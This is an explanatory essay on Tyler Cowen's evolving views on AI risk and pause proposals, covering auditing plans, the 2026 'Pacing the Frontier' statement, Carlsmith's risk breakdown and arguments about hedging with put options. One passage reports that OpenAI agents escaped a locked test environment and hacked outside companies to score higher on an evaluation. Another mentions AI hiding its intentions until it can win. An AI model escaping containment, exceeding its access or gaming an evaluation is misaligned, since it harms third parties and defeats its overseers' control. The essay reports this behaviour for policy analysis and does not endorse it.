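Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen about China and about the pause. He thought labs would spend the six months preparing a bigger training run, and that alignment research was going so badly that extra time would not help it much. He also worried about crying wolf, since the models of 2023 were not yet catastrophically dangerous. America has a limited lead over China and can use it for a delay only once. He would save the pause until testers found credible evidence of an imminent threat, or until after an AI equivalent of 9/11.

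Yet he rejected the choice between stasis and plunging ahead, and compared it with the pandemic, when one camp wanted to lock down forever and another wanted to let the virus spread unchecked. He thought it was better to speed up the vaccines while people took sensible precautions. He recalled that the German health minister first said nothing needed to be done because COVID was not a worry, then within about two days said nothing could be done because it was inevitable. In his view, Cowen's "this is all happening anyway" resembled the minister's second position.

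For AI, the vaccine would be an alignment effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that rushed COVID vaccines into production. He wanted it to have billions of dollars and the best machine learning researchers, with private money if the government proved useless. The precaution would be independent testing before a lab released a powerful model. Auditors would check whether the model could help build a bioweapon, or copy itself across the internet and resist attempts to shut it down. If it could, and it failed its safety checks, the lab would hold it back until it passed. Otherwise labs could move ahead quickly. Auditors might also check whether a lab could protect its models from spies.

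This plan is more practical than either the letter's or Cowen's, and it meets several of Cowen's objections because it does not require Congress to act or stop American labs while China catches up. Its weak point is timing, since a rule about what labs may release does not cover harm that happens during training or testing. Mowshowitz noted that if GPT-4 had been dangerous enough for ARC's tests to catch, even training it would have been unsafe. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

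### The calls to slow down in 2026

OpenAI paused its own training because of the breach. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. Anthropic had already written in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

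On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026), including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Cowen had complained in 2023 that the pause letter contained no practicable recommendations, whereas this statement contains a modest one.

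A few days earlier, according to The AI Daily Brief, nearly all the big technology companies had signed a public appeal asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Cowen had named open source as one reason nobody could turn back, and by 2026 most of the industry supported it. Those who wanted the government's help also had reason to doubt that it would act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who takes a whole day to say hello. He contrasts this with AI, which went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in only four years.

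Even so, Cowen's report that Washington was calm about AI is now out of date. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that Trump moved in the summer of 2026 from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of frontier models, because of what they could do to cybersecurity. Cowen was probably right, though, that arguments from LessWrong would not be what changed Washington's mood.

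Cowen feared that a pause would politicise AI, which has since happened without one. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the building of data centres until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity bills. Transformer says the bill has virtually no chance of passing and criticises it for not defining "safe" or "effective". Because the ban would end only when Congress had met several vague conditions, it is close to what Cowen meant by a permanent pause. The bill would also add sweeping export controls to stop AI work from moving abroad, but it contains no route to an international treaty.

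No general pause has followed, and there is still no agreed design for the hardest part, an arrangement that would bind China. Aschenbrenner thought such an arrangement would be unstable. He argued that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s worked because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat could gain little. If the leading AI labs halted while the technology kept getting cheaper, a cheat could quickly overtake everyone. The Washington Free Beacon makes a related point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began with five recognised nuclear states and has since seen four more countries acquire the bomb. Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is a failure for a treaty meant to abolish a danger, but a rather good result for one meant to buy time, which the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" want to be able to do.

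## How did Cowen's view of AI safety develop after 2023?

In March 2023 Cowen advised against arguing with predictions of doom on the predictors' own terms. Two months later, on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, he proposed his own test, which was whether the worriers had a model. He said that people who worry about climate change or a pandemic can show you models that you can inspect and test against data, but that he had found none for an AI catastrophe. He also thought the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain, according to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*. He later added a second test, asking what the worriers do with their money.

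### The demand for a model

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already split the case for worry into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People are able to build capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
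| An aligned version is much harder to build than a misaligned one that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5 per cent, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 per cent. After Cowen's challenge, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander built a computer model based on the same argument that let people enter their own figures and see the result.

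Cowen had asked for something he could test against data, but Carlsmith's six probabilities are one careful person's opinions. Changing the two 40 per cent estimates to 80 per cent raises the total from 5 to about 21 per cent, and Carlsmith could not have determined by experiment which figures to use. Still, the breakdown is useful in one way a model should be, since it lets a sceptic say which step is wrong.

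The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner came closer to the kind of work Cowen's profession recognises. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they compare futures ranging from extinction to abundance and ask how much a person who wants the best expected outcome would spend on making AI safer. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending, and that in some cases the person would rather nobody built the technology. But they assume the probability of extinction, so their result gives someone who thinks it negligible no reason to revise that estimate.

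It is hard to see what model could have satisfied Cowen completely. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, a model that predicts them is an example of the "illusion of predictability" he had warned about in March. He also had no model for his own expectation that the good would considerably outweigh the bad. His demand makes sense as a request for clear assumptions, but the lack of a tested model is little evidence of how large the risk is. A model of AI takeover can't be tested against past cases, the way climate models can be tested against more than a century of temperature records.

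### Why don't the worriers short the market?

Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints a November 2024 essay from the blog Model Thinking, which sets out Cowen's challenge to people who expect AI to do enormous damage. He argues that they could show their sincerity by shorting the market (placing trades that pay if prices fall), and that by not doing so, they make light of their own warnings. The essay's own advice is that "the end times portfolio is long", meaning that worried people should own shares.

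Suppose a share costs 100 today, and AI leads either to a boom that triples its price or to human extinction. To short the share, you borrow it, sell it for 100, and promise to buy it back later. In the boom, you pay 300 to buy it back and lose 200. In the extinction, you gain 100 but are dead and can't spend it. The short therefore loses money in the only future where money is useful, whether you put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or 85.

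The journalist Tom Chivers gave Cowen more or less this answer in 2026. Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller chance that AI would kill everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026) that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe", when prices have collapsed and people are still alive to collect on their bets. He wants worriers to own shares as usual and spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on put options, rather than bet everything on a fall. A put is the right to sell at a fixed price for a limited time, so its buyer can lose only the fee. If the worriers turn out to be wrong, he says, they can think of the puts as a mistaken insurance policy.

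This version of the example adds a survivable crash and a one-year put that costs 1 and lets its owner sell at 70. The prices are invented.

| Position | Boom, price goes to 300 | Crash, price falls to 50 | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the share | +200 | −50 | Money is no use |
| Short the share | −200 | +50 | Money is no use |
| Own the share and a put | +199 | −31 | Money is no use |

The put pays 20 in the crash, so it is a fair bet if the chance of a crash is one in twenty each year. Anyone who thinks a crash is more likely than that should want it, and cautious people might buy it at worse odds, since money is worth more to them after a crash. Cowen is right that worried people can own shares and still hedge.

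Cowen also takes their failure to buy puts as a sign that "deep down" they don't believe what they say, though this is a much weaker inference. Most Californian homeowners have no earthquake insurance, but few doubt that there will be earthquakes. The hedge also pays off only if the trouble builds up in public, share prices fall as a result, and this happens before the fees exceed the gain. In the example, the fees from twenty quiet years would use up the whole payout. Someone who expects an AI to hide its intentions until it can win would have no chance to cash in beforehand, and share prices might even rise if AI-run companies were thriving while people lost control. In an earlier list, Cowen had marked ten replies of this kind as "first-order wrong", including "I don't know when the world is going to end", and left readers to work out why, with a chatbot's help if necessary.

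A small example of his intermediate points came in September 2026. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) describes a "global panic" after a 27-year-old resigned from an AI company, and links to a report that warnings about AI had pushed down Nasdaq futures. A scare can evidently move markets, but a put that starts paying only after a fall of 30 per cent needs much more than a brief dip.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered Cowen that same month and predicted that Cowen would not be satisfied. Yglesias says people worried about AI safety have given him mostly bullish investment advice. He followed their advice to buy Nvidia, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some also recommended call options on index funds, which pay only if the market rises a long way. He explains that they believe AI will transform the world and might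 then kill everyone. The second belief is why they want different policies, but the first matters more for an investor. On the first, they agree with the optimists and disagree with people who think AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits that it is "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

Cowen had already dismissed long positions as "easy bets", because someone can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. That is fair for an index fund, but not for the call options, which expire worthless unless the boom comes, or for a fund that bets heavily on AI. Aschenbrenner later founded such a fund, Situational Awareness, which lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026, as Cowen reported in The Free Press. So the worriers have put money behind their first belief, sometimes at great risk. Cowen complains that they have put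 almost none behind the second, but nobody has found a good way to do that.

### Did the AI safety movement die in May 2024?

Cowen had been looking to markets for signs of AI doom since at least May 2024, when he wrote a Bloomberg column that Financial Advisor (2024) reprinted in full. He wrote that people would remember that month as the one when the AI safety movement died and the work of making AI safer "began in earnest". He meant the movement that had grown out of effective altruism, and he thought it had probably peaked with the pause letter.

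His first evidence was the federal policy guidance that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had just issued with his working group on AI. It offered a lot of support for research and development and treated America's lead as a matter of national security. Cowen concluded that lawmakers would rather face the risks of American AI than those of Chinese AI with no American counterweight, and he thought China's secrecy early in the pandemic had helped convince them. He saw the main obstacle as the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, including a California bill on advanced systems. California's governor vetoed that bill in September 2024, so Cowen judged the politics of the next year or two well.

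He then pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released major upgrades that spring, and that competition was increasing. The releases show that the movement had not stopped the labs, but people in the labs could still have been worried. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would later call for a slowdown.

The third item was the stock market, which was hitting new highs. Cowen wrote that this is not what we would expect "if the end of the world were nigh". He has a point if the end is both near and likely, because people who expected to die soon would sell their shares and spend the money. The argument is much weaker against the estimates that people worried about AI usually give. A 10 per cent chance of extinction spread over twenty years is about half a percentage point a year. For an investor, that is like a slightly higher interest rate, which the hope of an AI boom could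 easily outweigh.

Finally, Cowen noted that top scientists were not publishing models of an AI apocalypse in *Science* or *Nature*. He was right about models, but that same month *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Cowen was making a claim about academic opinion, so surveys of researchers are also relevant, even though they aren't models. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

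He also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter and then published a model in which AI raises world output only modestly. Cowen added that he thought Acemoglu was underestimating the technology, which weakens the example, since a paper that assumes weak AI offers no reassurance about strong AI. By October 2026 Acemoglu considered it "obvious" that current models do things misaligned with human objectives (quoted in Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). He blames "distorted intelligence" and not superintelligence, so he has not joined the people Cowen was writing about, but his position now gives Cowen little support against them. Cowen's remaining examples were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose latest book was more optimistic than his earlier work, and the closure of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, for reasons that Cowen said were unknown.

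In the accompanying Marginal Revolution post, *The death of the AI safety movement?*, Cowen narrowed the claim. He expected companies and governments to continue safety work in some form, but wrote that the school of thought he called "AI safetyism" had peaked. This is easier to defend than the claim that the movement had died, and it can be checked against later events.

Events after 2023 went against Cowen's view that the AI safety movement was finished. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit over safety fears, and dozens of politicians in America and elsewhere called for new safety rules. A week later Smith, who had broadly sided with Cowen in 2023, wrote in *Roundup #88* (2026) that AI risk had "exploded onto the national scene". Even Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), which opposes the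 movement, treats it as powerful, blaming the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Cowen was right that the pause letter's campaign had failed and that Washington cared more about leading China. But he was wrong to treat a bad year for the movement as its end, which is odd given his doubt that anyone can see far ahead. The Trump administration still heads Smith's list of groups that oppose a slowdown, because it fears for economic growth.

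In the other half of the column, Cowen argued that nobody could have made AI completely safe in advance, just as nobody worked out the safety of computers or the printing press beforehand. People dealt with problems case by case, and did not always succeed. He wrote that the best way to build safe AI was therefore to "forge ahead", put systems in front of users, and improve them along the way. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 partly supports him, since people survived the failure and could study it, but it happened during testing, before there were any users to learn from.

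Fixing problems case by case also works only if the fixes keep up with AI's progress. Amodei (2026) raised this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, when he changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. He argues that AI has advanced so fast since about the summer that companies must slow the growth of its capabilities to give "risk prevention" time to catch up. He and Cowen both want to learn from experience, but they disagree about whether there is time to do so at full speed.

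### Cowen in 2025 and 2026

Cowen changed his mind most about how soon powerful AI would come. In early 2022 he doubted that AGI was near, but when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he wrote on Marginal Revolution that he thought the model was AGI. In February 2026 he published *An AI Breakthrough That Will Go Down in History*, a Free Press column about AIs starting to write their own code.

The next month he released a monograph on the "pending AI revolution" in economics. Its last chapter is titled "Why Marginalism Will Dwindle, and What Will Replace It?" Marginalism is the economist's habit of asking what one more unit of something is worth. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) describes him there as lamenting that the intuitions economists built on this habit no longer seem to work.

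Cowen remained just as opposed to a slowdown. In March 2026 he argued in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* that a government might be tempted to slow AI, but that America's enemies would not do the same. He had made the same argument about China in 2023, but by 2026 he thought AGI had already arrived.

Cowen expects the economy to change much more slowly than the technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a talk he gave in New York in May 2026. Cowen predicted that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and that the most likely losers were lawyers, consultants and financiers who had spent decades collecting elite credentials. He estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the American economy, including government, health care and universities, would be very slow to adjust, so he expected AI to raise annual growth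 from 2 to 2.5 per cent, rather than to the 20 or 40 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley forecast. He thought the extra half point would be enough to bring the national debt under control.

The extra half a percentage point of annual growth that Cowen forecasts from AI would, if it lasted, make an economy about 16 per cent larger after thirty years. But starting a year late would leave output only about half a per cent below where it would have been. Counting output alone, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. This calculation leaves out the people whom earlier medical advances would have saved, and Cowen expects AI to lengthen lives considerably. Still, on his own growth forecast, most of the case against a short delay has to rest on his claims that a pause would not stay short, would not make anyone safer and would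 help China.

In these years he has written much about how people will cope with AI. He told the New York audience that people feel a loss of status more strongly than a gain, and that he had moved two-thirds of his time towards mentoring, speaking and other work with people. On 1 December 2026, Cowen (2026) argued in *AI is about to expose you* that the way people use AI reveals their character. He wrote that many users turn out to be lazy, while others show their curiosity by asking about the history of the place they are walking through.

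In August 2026 a friend asked Cowen what could stop AI or slow it significantly, and he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." He accepted that AI might be a bubble and that one or more of the big companies might go bankrupt. But he expected the foundations of AI to survive a crash, because Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash and people kept building homes after the housing crash. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes the market will end the race, but it is weaker against proposals for governments and labs to slow it on purpose, since Cowen allows in the same column that economic and political circumstances will affect the exact speed. A month later, Amodei asked for that speed to change.

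Cowen's agnosticism has become less even-handed since 2023. He now forecasts "a clear path for further progress" in AI and gives growth rates to the nearest half point. In 2023 he did not go as far as writing that AI would be fine, but in the August 2026 post on put options he suggested that the worriers themselves intuitively feel "it really won't be that bad after all", which he called "words to live by".
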